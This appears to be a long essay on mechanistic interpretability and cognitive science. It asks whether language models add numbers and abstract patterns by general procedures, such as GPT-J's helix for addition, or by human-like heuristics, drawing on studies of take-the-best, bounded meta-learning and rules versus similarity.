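Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three language models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because its neurons have a simpler design.

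They began with the way GPT-J represents a single number. After the first layer, the direction in which the model's state varied most followed the size of the number in nearly a straight line. The state also had parts that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step higher and a little further round. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a helix with one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

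helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine terms, and C is a matrix that places them in the model's state, which in GPT-J has 4,096 entries. C is the same for every number. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 100 gives the approximate size. (One of the nine terms, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number, so really only eight do any work.)

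Take 7 + 8. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The coordinates of 7 are a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and those of 8 are 0.309 and −0.951. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.309 × 0.309) − (−0.951 × −0.951) ≈ −0.095 − 0.905 = −1

sine of the sum = (−0.951 × 0.309) + (−0.309 × −0.951) ≈ −0.294 + 0.294 = 0

The point with these coordinates is half a turn from the start, at the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 8 is at 28.8 degrees. Their sum is at 54 degrees, the position of 15.

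Now suppose that the model scores possible answers as Nanda and colleagues' network does, with equal weight for each circle:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 14 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The number 15 scores highest, but 5 and 25 score almost as high because only their positions on the slowest circle differ from 15's. The numbers 15 and 115 have the same position on every circle, since each circle repeats after 100 steps, but they have different positions on the line because it keeps rising.

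### Does GPT-J use the helix?

A formula can describe a model's state well even if the model makes no use of what it describes. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used activation patching, but with the formula's output in place of real activity. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state at that number with the state that the formula gives for the original number, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. They did the same with the real state and with other descriptions of it. These are the largest effects at any layer:

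| What replaced the state at the first number | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real state | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix has about 86% of the effect of the real state. It also does better than the nine directions in which the states vary most. So the helix seems to capture the part of the state that matters for addition.

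Two checks make it unlikely that the formula succeeds merely because it is flexible. When the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, patching with it had no meaningful effect. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it worked better than the statistical directions. They also found that deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole state.

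The helix is less useful for some other tasks. It had nearly the full effect for subtracting 23 (7.05 out of 7.45), but only 5.16 out of 7.86 for multiplying by 1.5, where the statistical directions reached 6.65. GPT-J must therefore represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

### How the sum gets its own helix

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 mostly read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

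The formula for helix(a + b) describes the state at the last position very well, which supports the middle step. At some layers, patching with the formula's nine terms worked better than patching with 27 statistical directions. The inputs to individual neurons also fit the account, since important neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend mainly on a and b separately, while those in later layers depend mainly on a + b. GPT-J needed only about 1% of its neurons to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with simple periodic formulas, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance.

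Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model has helices for a and b before layer 14 and a helix for a + b a few layers later, but they couldn't find the multiplications of sines and cosines that should turn the first two into the third. They hypothesize that the model uses the trigonometric identities. The missing step is important because the neurons in between might produce the right helix by some other method, perhaps even by many partial rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

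The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Llama3.1-8B represents the numbers being added as helices, but the helix for the sum had weaker effects in this model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it probably uses a modified algorithm. This is a difficulty for the view because Llama3.1-8B is by far the best of the three at addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model could add numbers along a line instead of using circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they added numbers by adding positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right. With a hundred numbers on one line, a tiny displacement turns 57 into 58. Those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so the circles can correct for an imprecise line.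 The line can also distinguish numbers that a circle puts at the same point.

Some evidence also suggests that a helix helps models learn arithmetic. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) built one into small language models whose training data included 2% arithmetic. Accuracy on held-out arithmetic, averaged over training, was about 50 percentage points higher with the helix at each of five model sizes. In the three largest models, it was about 78% with the helix and between 24% and 28% without it. This helps explain why ordinary training might produce a helix, but it doesn't show that the models use the Clock to add.

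### Patterns over arbitrary words

Addition is an unusual task because a model will have seen most small sums, or very similar ones, in its training data. Random words avoid this problem. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B prompts such as:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The next token should be "ks" because each complete line has the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Other prompts had the pattern ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. The researchers drew the tokens at random, so knowing which words tend to occur together would not help. After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time. Psychologists have cited results from the same kind of task as evidence that people, including seven-month-old infants, learn abstract rules.

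Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads. An attention head selects which earlier positions to take information from and separately determines what information to copy from them.

The first stage takes place in early layers, at the third item of each example. When the model reaches the second "iac", certain heads compare it with the items before it and find a match in the first position. They copy mainly the position of the match, not the word itself. The result is a label for the role of "iac" in its line, which we can call A. At the second "ptest", the same heads produce the same label. In an ABB line, they would find the match in the second position and produce the label B. Yang and colleagues call these symbol abstraction heads.

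In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt, where the answer goes. They take information from the third item of each example, which was labeled A both times, and predict that the next item will also have the role A. At this point the model has in effect determined the role of the next word, but not the word itself.

Retrieval heads in later layers supply the word by attending to the item with role A in the unfinished line, "ks", and raising its logit. If the role had been B, they would have raised the logit of "ixe".

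### Testing the three stages

Yang and colleagues tested the first stage with a second prompt made from the same words in a different order:

ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^

This prompt has the pattern ABB, but its right answer is also "ks", and the third item of each example is the same in both prompts. Suppose we copy the activity of the symbol abstraction heads at those third items from this prompt into the original one. Nothing should change if the heads carry only words, but if they carry roles, the model should treat the original examples as ABB and move towards "ixe". Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, it would be hard to explain such a change by saying that the patch had copied over the answer.

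The researchers measured the change as

s = [L\*(ixe) − L\*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

where L is a logit before patching and L\* the logit after it. A positive score means that the patch moved the model towards "ixe". They tested symbolic induction heads with the same two prompts but patched the end of the prompt instead. For retrieval heads, they kept the ABA pattern and swapped only the last two words, so that the second prompt's answer really was "ixe".

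The scores were positive where the account predicts. Patches that changed the role worked in early layers at the third items and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt, while those that changed the word worked in later layers. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 attention heads had significant scores. The threshold was strict enough that, if no head had any real effect, the chance of even one passing would be less than 5%.

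The heads were also necessary. As the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated random or low-scoring heads, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

To check that the labels didn't depend on particular words, they trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' activity, then tested it on prompts with entirely different words. It was right more than 98% of the time for both symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads. The heads' activity still contained some information about the words, so the labels are not perfectly abstract, but part of the activity represents a word's role the same way for any word.

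Scores for symbolic induction and ordinary induction were almost unrelated across heads, with a correlation of 0.11. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model uses ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. That process is enough to complete a name that has already appeared in a text.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the same three stages in three model families and found larger effects on behaviour. Copying activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Copying activity at the induction stage worked even between prompts with no words in common, so the copied activity can't have been carrying a particular word.

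### How general are the roles?

Yang and colleagues studied 13 models. Those from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families did almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. We would expect this pattern if the mechanism is responsible for the ability, but the GPT-2 models differ from the others in many other ways, including size and age.

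The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and analogies between words, such as pairs of opposites. However, the word analogies often involved different heads, so the models seem to have learned the same strategy several times rather than a single mechanism for every abstract rule. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that small networks with sufficiently varied training data also developed symbol abstraction heads, but used a single rotation of their internal state in place of the other two stages.

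The main task is also very simple. There are only two patterns, so the label A or B amounts to an instruction to repeat either the first item or the second. The mechanism works for almost any words, but it is not general in the rules it can represent. Someone who thinks models have only shallow heuristics could accept the whole experiment and reply that "repeat the first item" is a rather shallow rule.

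I don't think this reply entirely succeeds. The task requires only the role of each item, so the three stages make up a general procedure within the task, though a short one.

### The case against "just statistics"

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue against what they call the deflationary view. On this view, a language model only matches superficial statistical patterns, like a vastly larger version of a program that counts how often "dog" or "cat" follows "the best pet is a". The extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", which gives intelligent replies by looking them up in an enormous table.

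People often support the deflationary view by pointing out that models learn only to predict the next token. Beckmann and Queloz reply that this describes what training rewards, but not how a model makes its predictions. A network can get better at predicting sums by memorising more of them or by learning to add.

Their positive argument starts from a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet did this with an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A model has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts and can track changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of facts with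 a rule that connects them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network started with thousands of separate answers and ended with one compact computation that produced those answers and the rest. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this meets the usual philosophical conditions for understanding, since the computation unifies many facts, relies on mathematical truths and lets the network handle new cases. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the rule is fixed once training ends. A model with "fluid" understanding could discover a new principle while working on a problem. Yang and colleagues' model seems to fall in between, because training fixed its heads but the model uses them to infer from two examples which pattern applies.

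If the deflationary view says that models only ever match surface patterns, one clear exception refutes it, and there are now several. But the clearest exception is a one-layer network that never learned any language. Beckmann and Queloz also include "complex heuristics based on shallow correlations" in the deflationary view, and evidence against word counting is not necessarily evidence against those heuristics. For example, the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied don't count words, but they still look like a bag of heuristics.

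Beckmann and Queloz accept that models contain many heuristics. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that range from memorised text to general circuits and mostly work in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom talk to one another.

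Proponents of this view also cite research distinguishing weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. This suggests that some of a model's general abilities can be separated from what it has memorised.

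If models are such mixtures, we have to ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer, rather than whether a model as a whole uses shortcuts or general procedures. A correct answer may not have come from a general procedure, which is why Beckmann and Queloz think good performance gives us less reason to trust a model than to trust a person.

### Can a general procedure make mistakes?

GPT-J got almost a fifth of its sums wrong. It is unclear why it would make so many mistakes if it had a general procedure for adding two-digit numbers.

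One reply is that a model can have a general procedure and still make mistakes in carrying it out. A child who knows column subtraction may still forget to borrow, and a model that adds angles may represent them slightly inaccurately or convert the result into the wrong number. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's wrong numerical answers and found that 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but rejected that explanation because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

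A fault in reading the helix seems more likely. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly, as 5 and 25 do in the table for 7 + 8. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model's answers are more often too low than too high.

This kind of reply could explain away any mistake, so it is useful only if the proposed procedure predicts which mistakes a model will make. The Clock does predict errors of 10, but so does a bag of heuristics, as in the earlier example where 168 was the strongest alternative to 158. GPT-J's mistakes are therefore consistent with a general procedure but are not evidence for one.

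A more useful test is whether greater precision would remove the mistakes. If GPT-J placed every number exactly on its helix and read the result exactly, it would get every sum right, because the circles and the line together identify each number. Greater precision would not help a model that compares lengths using only coarse cues.

A model can also make mistakes because another mechanism overrides a general one. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, that found a circuit that handled logical form correctly. Mechanisms that respond to content sometimes overrode it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being edible fruits. Someone who saw only its answers might conclude that it had no grasp of logical form. Yang and colleagues point out that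 people show similar content effects, and they leave open whether imperfectly abstract symbols cause these effects in either people or models.

Noise and interference can't explain every failure. GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, and Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their account to sums of numbers below 100. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits even when models had better internal information about numbers. It concludes that training can produce "local arithmetic geometry" without a rule for extending addition further, but concedes that longer sums also test whether a model can represent longer numbers. A helix that works up to 99 is therefore not yet a general procedure for addition, though it may be one for two-digit numbers.

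## The case for and against the comparison with human shortcuts

Even if language models use shortcuts for some tasks, those shortcuts may have little in common with human ones. The main reason to expect a resemblance is that brains and networks both have limited capacity and adapt to their learning environment. Because they can't store an exact procedure for everything, they should learn to rely on simple rules that suit the problems they usually encounter. Critics can reply that a simple rule saves a network no computation, that a bag of heuristics combines cues while take-the-best relies on a single one, and that a single forward pass can't search for cues or stop early.

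### How limited capacity can produce heuristics

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, turned the argument from limited capacity into a working model. They trained a small neural network to choose between two options, each described by four numerical cues, as a person might choose between two films by their ratings and awards. The better option has the higher score, a weighted sum of its cues plus random noise. Each task consists of ten choices with the same weights, and the weights change between tasks. After each choice the network receives the right answer, so it can gradually estimate the weights.

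It uses its estimates to calculate the probability that option A is better:

P(A is better) = Φ(μ · x / √(2σ² + xᵀΨx))

In this formula, x lists the differences between A's cues and B's, and μ lists the estimated weights, so μ · x is the weighted sum of the differences. The denominator grows with the noise, σ, and with the uncertainty about the weights, Ψ. Φ turns the quotient into a probability, which is 0.5 if the quotient is zero and close to 1 if it is large and positive.

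Training adjusts the network's connections over many tasks to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = average over tasks of [sum over the ten choices of −log P(right answer)] + β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first part is small if the network gives high probabilities to the right answers. The second part penalizes complexity. The distribution q describes the connection strengths that the network has learned, and p describes their default values. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to specify q for someone who already knows p, which is roughly the space needed to store what the network has learned. Under p, connections are most likely to be zero, so when β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is high, the network keeps only the most useful connections.

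If β is zero, storage carries no penalty and the network approximates ideal Bayesian inference. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta-learned models of cognition* that, on average, no prediction method gives the right answers a higher log-probability than Bayesian inference does, so training for log-probability pushes a network towards it.

The estimated weights show which strategy the network is using. Suppose that A beats B by 2 on the first cue and loses by 1 on each of the others:

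| Estimated weights | Strategy | Weighted sum | Choice | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | One reason | 2 | A | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Equal weighting | −1 | B | 0 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Weighted combination | 1 | A | 0.38 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, here measures how unequal the weights are. With four cues it runs from 0, when all the weights are equal, to 0.75, when one cue has all the weight.

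Binz and colleagues trained networks for three environments. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. With β at 0.01, the network put nearly all the weight on a single cue. In the second, high values were always good but the cues came in random order, and the network weighted them almost equally. In the third, neither regularity was available, and the network used all kinds of weighted combinations.

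These results make sense if the network has to be simple. When the most important cue always comes first, the network can ignore the other three and needs to learn only the sign of that cue's weight. When high values are always good, it can add up the cues without learning anything about the particular task. When neither is true, no fixed rule works for every task, so the network has to keep the connections that estimate the cues' weights.

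Networks with no penalty on storage tended towards the two heuristics only early in each task, when they had received few answers. So the environment alone did not produce the heuristics, and neither did the storage penalty alone, since the network in the third environment also had that penalty.

### Three experiments with people

Binz and colleagues then gave the same kind of task to students at the University of Marburg. The students saw four numbers for each of two aliens, chose which alien would win a sports contest, and found out whether they were right. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices. One group knew that the numbers were in order of importance, another knew that higher numbers always helped, and a third knew neither. The researchers worked out which strategy best explained each student's choices.

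| What the students knew | Students | Correct choices | Best description of most students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the cues | 28 | 68.3% | A single cue (23 students) |
| Directions of the cues | 24 | 73.9% | Equal weighting (all 24) |
| Neither, with only two cues | 27 | 71.6% | The bounded model, which here combines weighted cues (22) |

All three results fit the predictions. The students also improved within each task but not from one task to the next, as we would expect if they had acquired their strategies before the experiment. Binz and colleagues leave open whether people acquire these strategies through evolution or through experience.

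The third result needs some caution. The researchers first ran that experiment with four cues, and many students scored close to chance. The pattern was the same but weaker, so they simplified the task. The competing model in the first two experiments was also somewhat weak, because the "ideal observer", which represented full statistical inference, did not use the ranking or the directions that the students had been told about. Even so, changing one sentence of the instructions moved nearly everyone from one heuristic to another.

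### From a small network to a language model

Training a language model closely resembles the first part of the objective, since it also minimises −log P(right answer), where the right answer is the next token. The second part has no exact counterpart, but a language model must fit everything it learns into a fixed number of connections, and developers often add weight decay.

However, limited capacity doesn't always favour shortcuts. In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay removed memorised sums and left a general procedure, presumably because representing numbers on a few circles takes less capacity than storing thousands of separate answers. By the same reasoning, the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B looks wasteful, because it uses about 3,200 neurons for subtraction, whereas written subtraction needs only 200 memorised cases.

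A possible explanation is that written subtraction repeats one step for each digit, and a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer to repeat it. The model would need another copy of the step in a later layer for each digit. The capacity argument therefore predicts a shortcut only where the exact procedure would take up more of the network than the shortcut, which depends on the architecture as well as the task.

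### What does a shortcut save?

People often use heuristics to save effort. Binz and colleagues note that the take-the-best heuristic is more common when people have to pay for each cue or retrieve it from memory. In one experiment, it best described 72% of participants with a heavy working-memory load, compared with 56% of those without one.

A language model saves no comparable effort during a forward pass. It multiplies its state by the same matrices whichever neurons become active, so "2 + 2 =" takes about as much computation as "226 − 68 =". If heuristics exist to save effort, it is hard to see what a model would gain from them.

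One reply is that storage can be scarce even if time is not. Binz and colleagues penalized their network for using storage but not for taking time, and it still acquired heuristics. People seem to save storage and time together, though, since students whose choices fitted a simpler version of the model also tended to answer faster.

Training can also be scarce. Nanda and colleagues' network needed thousands of extra passes through its data before it relied on its general procedure, and a language model may see too few examples of some tasks to learn a general procedure for them. It might then finish training with only rules that cover the common cases.

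Another reply, from Gigerenzer (2008) in *Why Heuristics Work*, is that mental limits were never the only reason to use heuristics. Some problems, such as chess, are intractable, meaning that neither a mind nor a machine can find the best solution in a feasible time. *Heuristics in philosophy* adds that updating beliefs would also be intractable for both without the assumption that small changes don't matter.

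Gigerenzer's other reason is that simple rules can work better with noisy data, as take-the-best did against regression. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for work on how best to divide money among investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally. When researchers compared equal splitting with 12 optimising methods on seven investment problems, none of the 12 did better. With 50 assets, the optimising methods would have needed about 500 years of data to outperform equal splitting.

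These reasons may well apply to a model that predicts ordinary text, which is noisy and varied, but they can't explain shortcuts in subtraction, which is easy to compute and has no noise. For arithmetic, the comparison has to be based on the model's limited capacity or limited training.

The objection that shortcuts don't save models effort is also much weaker for models that reason in writing, because every extra token requires another forward pass. When Qwen3-4B skipped a unit conversion because one quantity was obviously larger, it saved computation.

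### Adding up the cues

A bag of heuristics adds many contributions at once, so several weak cues can outweigh a strong one. Psychologists call such a strategy compensatory. Take-the-best is noncompensatory because once a cue distinguishes between the options, no combination of lower-ranked cues can change the choice.

With the made-up logits used earlier for 226 − 68, for example, 173 scores 2 for being in the right range and 258 scores 4 on the other three rules, so 258 has the higher total. A procedure that checked the range first and then stopped would choose 173.

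In how it combines evidence, a bag of heuristics is more like the standard psychologists use to judge heuristics than like take-the-best. If cues are independent of one another once the answer is known, Bayes' rule amounts to adding up their log-odds. Logits are also logarithmic, so a model that adds them combines evidence in roughly the form a statistician would recommend, though its weights may still be badly wrong.

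One reply is that some human heuristics also work by adding. Binz and colleagues count equal weighting as a heuristic, and Gigerenzer counts equal splitting as one. Equal weighting uses every cue and ignores only how much each one matters, but ignoring that information is enough to meet Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition of a heuristic. *Heuristics in philosophy* also discusses an additive heuristic for combining reasons.

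This reply shows that adding doesn't rule out a heuristic, but it doesn't show that a bag of heuristics resembles equal weighting. Neurons contribute different amounts, which the model has learned. Researchers could at least measure how far the contributions in an arithmetic circuit are from equal by calculating their Gini coefficient.

A weighted sum can also make the same choices as take-the-best. With yes-or-no cues, this happens whenever each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller weights, as with 4, 2 and 1. With only two cues, any unequal weights are enough. The models that Sasaki and colleagues studied, which relied largely on two coarse cues, may therefore make the same choices as a shortcut that stops at one cue, even though they process both.

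People also often add up weighted cues. In most of the studies that Binz and colleagues review, people who had all the information in front of them did not use take-the-best. Some experiments found that people could combine many cues very quickly. A model is in a similar position during a forward pass, since using one more cue takes no extra computation. So a bag of heuristics may be quite like the kind of human judgement that psychologists usually contrast with heuristics.

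### Search and stopping

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe a heuristic with three rules: how to search for information, when to stop searching, and how to decide. Psychologists can observe how people search and when they stop by hiding the information on a screen and recording which pieces a participant clicks to reveal.

An ordinary forward pass has no equivalent of stopping early. Every layer runs, even if the right answer is already far ahead of the alternatives halfway through. Layers run in a fixed order, but all the neurons within a layer act at the same time, and none of them can stop the remaining computation.

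One answer is that search is not essential even to one-reason decisions. The single-cue rule in Binz and colleagues' study involves no search, because the two options' exact values on a cue almost always differ, so there is no need for a second cue. The network that learned the rule still received all four cues but gave three of them almost no weight. Someone who thinks search is essential could fairly object that the network only reproduces the choices of a person who looks at one cue.

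Researchers also disagree about how people search for evidence. Binz and colleagues mention research in which people adjusted the length of their search to the evidence they had gathered. This fits take-the-best less well than it fits models in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold.

A model that reasons in writing can search for facts one at a time, such as facts about two cities it is comparing, and stop to answer at any point. But its text may not show what decided the answer. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) points to evidence that models sometimes represent the correct answer internally before they write out the reasoning, in which case the reasoning may be a rationalisation. A better test would be to change facts that the model did not mention and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the model was not using take-the-best.

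### One word with several meanings

*Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture* (Chow, 2011) shows that researchers use the word "heuristic" in sometimes inconsistent ways, though the argument so far has treated it as having a single meaning. Polya used it for the study of how people solve problems, and the techniques he recommended included drawing a diagram and looking for a related problem. Simon applied it to any part of a program that helps the program find solutions in a reasonable time, and he explicitly denied that a heuristic has to fail on some problems. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, described heuristics as procedures that work only most of the time. A set of neurons that quickly got every sum right could therefore be a heuristic by Simon's definition but not by Fodor's.

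Chow argues that the definition of heuristics as procedures that don't guarantee a correct answer is too broad. Most real problems, such as whether to accept a job, have no procedure that guarantees one, so any method people used would count as a heuristic, and saying that people use heuristics would be trivial. The same problem arises when a language model drafts a letter. Under this definition, saying that a model uses heuristics is informative only for tasks like subtraction, where some procedure does guarantee a correct answer.

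Chow defines heuristics as cognitive procedures that satisfice (settle for a good-enough result), take few mental resources to select and carry out, and exploit the way information is organised. They must also make some use of concepts. This requirement excludes reflexes, "computational heuristics" such as rules for searching a decision tree, and probably the behaviour of the copepod, a tiny crustacean that steers to get as much light as possible on its eye.

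Under this distinction, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may or may not count as a human-like shortcut. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that models connect the different ways the same thing can appear, models may have something like concepts, and some of their shortcuts could count as human-like. If they are wrong, those shortcuts are in the same category as the decision tree.

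The ambiguity is a problem for critics of the comparison too. Take-the-best involves search and stopping, but equal weighting doesn't, and Tversky and Kahneman described representativeness without them. The absence of search and stopping from a forward pass therefore can't show that models have no human-like heuristics. Both sides need to say which human heuristic they mean and which of its features matter.

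### The comparison feature by feature

No single account of human heuristics includes every feature in this table, so the middle column gives one account that does include each.

| Feature of human heuristics | An account that includes it | What is known of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores part of the information | Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier | Single neurons and coarse cues do this, but a whole bag of heuristics may use enough information to determine the answer |
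| Takes little effort | Chow | A shortcut saves almost nothing within a forward pass, but it can shorten written reasoning |
| Takes little storage | Binz and colleagues | Capacity is limited, but the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B are not obviously compact |
| Relies on one cue or weights cues equally | Binz and colleagues | In arithmetic, many neurons contribute by different amounts; in comparisons of quantities, two coarse cues predict most of the preference |
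| Looks up cues in order | Gigerenzer and Goldstein | A forward pass has no such search; written reasoning makes it possible |
| Stops once a cue decides | Gigerenzer and Goldstein | Every layer runs in a forward pass; written reasoning can stop early, but the text may not show what decided the answer |
| Replaces a hard question with an easier one | Kahneman and Frederick | "Which number is larger?" may partly stand in for "which length is greater?" |
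| Suits the structure of its environment | Todd and Gigerenzer | Training fits the rules to the data, but this does not show that they are the best rules for a model of that size |
| Uses concepts | Chow | This depends on whether a model's internal features count as concepts |

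## How following a rule differs from matching a pattern

People who think language models learn general procedures often say the models follow rules, and people who disagree often reply that the models only match patterns. Testing either claim requires first saying how the two differ. Psychologists faced the same problem in studying people long before language models existed. A child who calls an unfamiliar animal a dog may be applying a rule, such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", or may have noticed that it looks like the neighbours' dog. The second method is called similarity-based generalisation, which means treating a new case like the most similar remembered ones.

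### Rules and similarity can imitate each other

The distinction seems obvious, but Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, begin with the worry that it may collapse. Take any rule R that gives an output for every input, and define the dissimilarity of two inputs as

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

Suppose the rule R is subtraction. The problems 226 − 68 and 160 − 2 both give 158, so the distance D between them is 0 and they count as perfectly similar. A system that answered each new problem by finding a remembered one at distance 0 and giving its answer would always be right. We could describe this system as relying on similarity, although computing D requires doing the subtraction. Similarity matching can also be described as following a rule, because any method of measuring similarity is a procedure that someone could write down as a rule.

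Hahn and Chater reply that ordinary similarity depends on what two things have in common, comes in degrees, and is greatest when the things are identical. D has only two values and makes 160 − 2 as similar to 226 − 68 as 226 − 68 is to itself, so it isn't similarity in the ordinary sense. In the other direction, a system can compare things without storing a description of how it does so. Even if it did store one, that rule would be so general that calling the system "rule-based" would tell us almost nothing.

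A more realistic example comes from experiments with imaginary animals. Suppose an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of these features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Someone could get the same answers by comparing each animal with a typical builder that has all three features. A single artificial neuron could also get them by adding 1 for each feature and firing when the total reaches 2. The three methods give the same answers for all eight possible combinations of features, so you can't tell from the answers which method was used. But the methods may differ in how a learner acquires them, how easily they change, and how much noise affects them.

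### A grid of four methods

Hahn and Chater distinguish such methods by how a system matches a new case with what it has stored. A match is strict if the stored condition either holds or doesn't, and partial if it can hold by degrees. The stored item can also be more abstract than the new case or equally specific. Suppose a new animal is large, brown and furry, barks and has teeth. The rule about dogs includes only two of those features, whereas a memory of the neighbours' dog may include them all.

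| | Stored item is more abstract than the new case | Stored item is as specific as the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Rule: "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" | Memory bank: a list of individual animals and what each one is |
| Partial match | Prototype: a list of typical dog features, of which a new animal needs most | Exemplar memory: remembered dogs, which one compares with the new animal |

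A memory bank can't generalise because it covers only the cases stored in it. Where prototypes fit depends on how the word is defined. A prototype that is an "average dog", as detailed as a real one, would belong with the exemplars. Theories of similarity differ on whether comparing an animal with a list of typical features counts as similarity, and Hahn and Chater leave that question open.

Abstraction in the grid is relative. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or treat it as a known case that suggests gorillas like bananas too. So finding an abstract representation inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it as a rule. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, could be part of either kind of process.

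Human heuristics include both rules and processes closer to pattern matching. Take-the-best is a rule because it has strict conditions, such as whether only one of two cities has a soccer team in the top league. People who think Steve must be a librarian are partially matching him to a stereotype, which is closer to using a prototype.

### Planets and motorists

A system can behave exactly as a rule describes without following the rule. Newton's laws describe the orbits of the planets, but the planets contain no representation of those laws. A motorist who stops at a red light does so partly because they know the traffic regulations. Hahn and Chater call the planets' behaviour rule-describable and the motorist's rule following. In rule following, a stored representation of the rule helps to cause the behaviour. Without this requirement, every regular process in nature would count as rule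 following.

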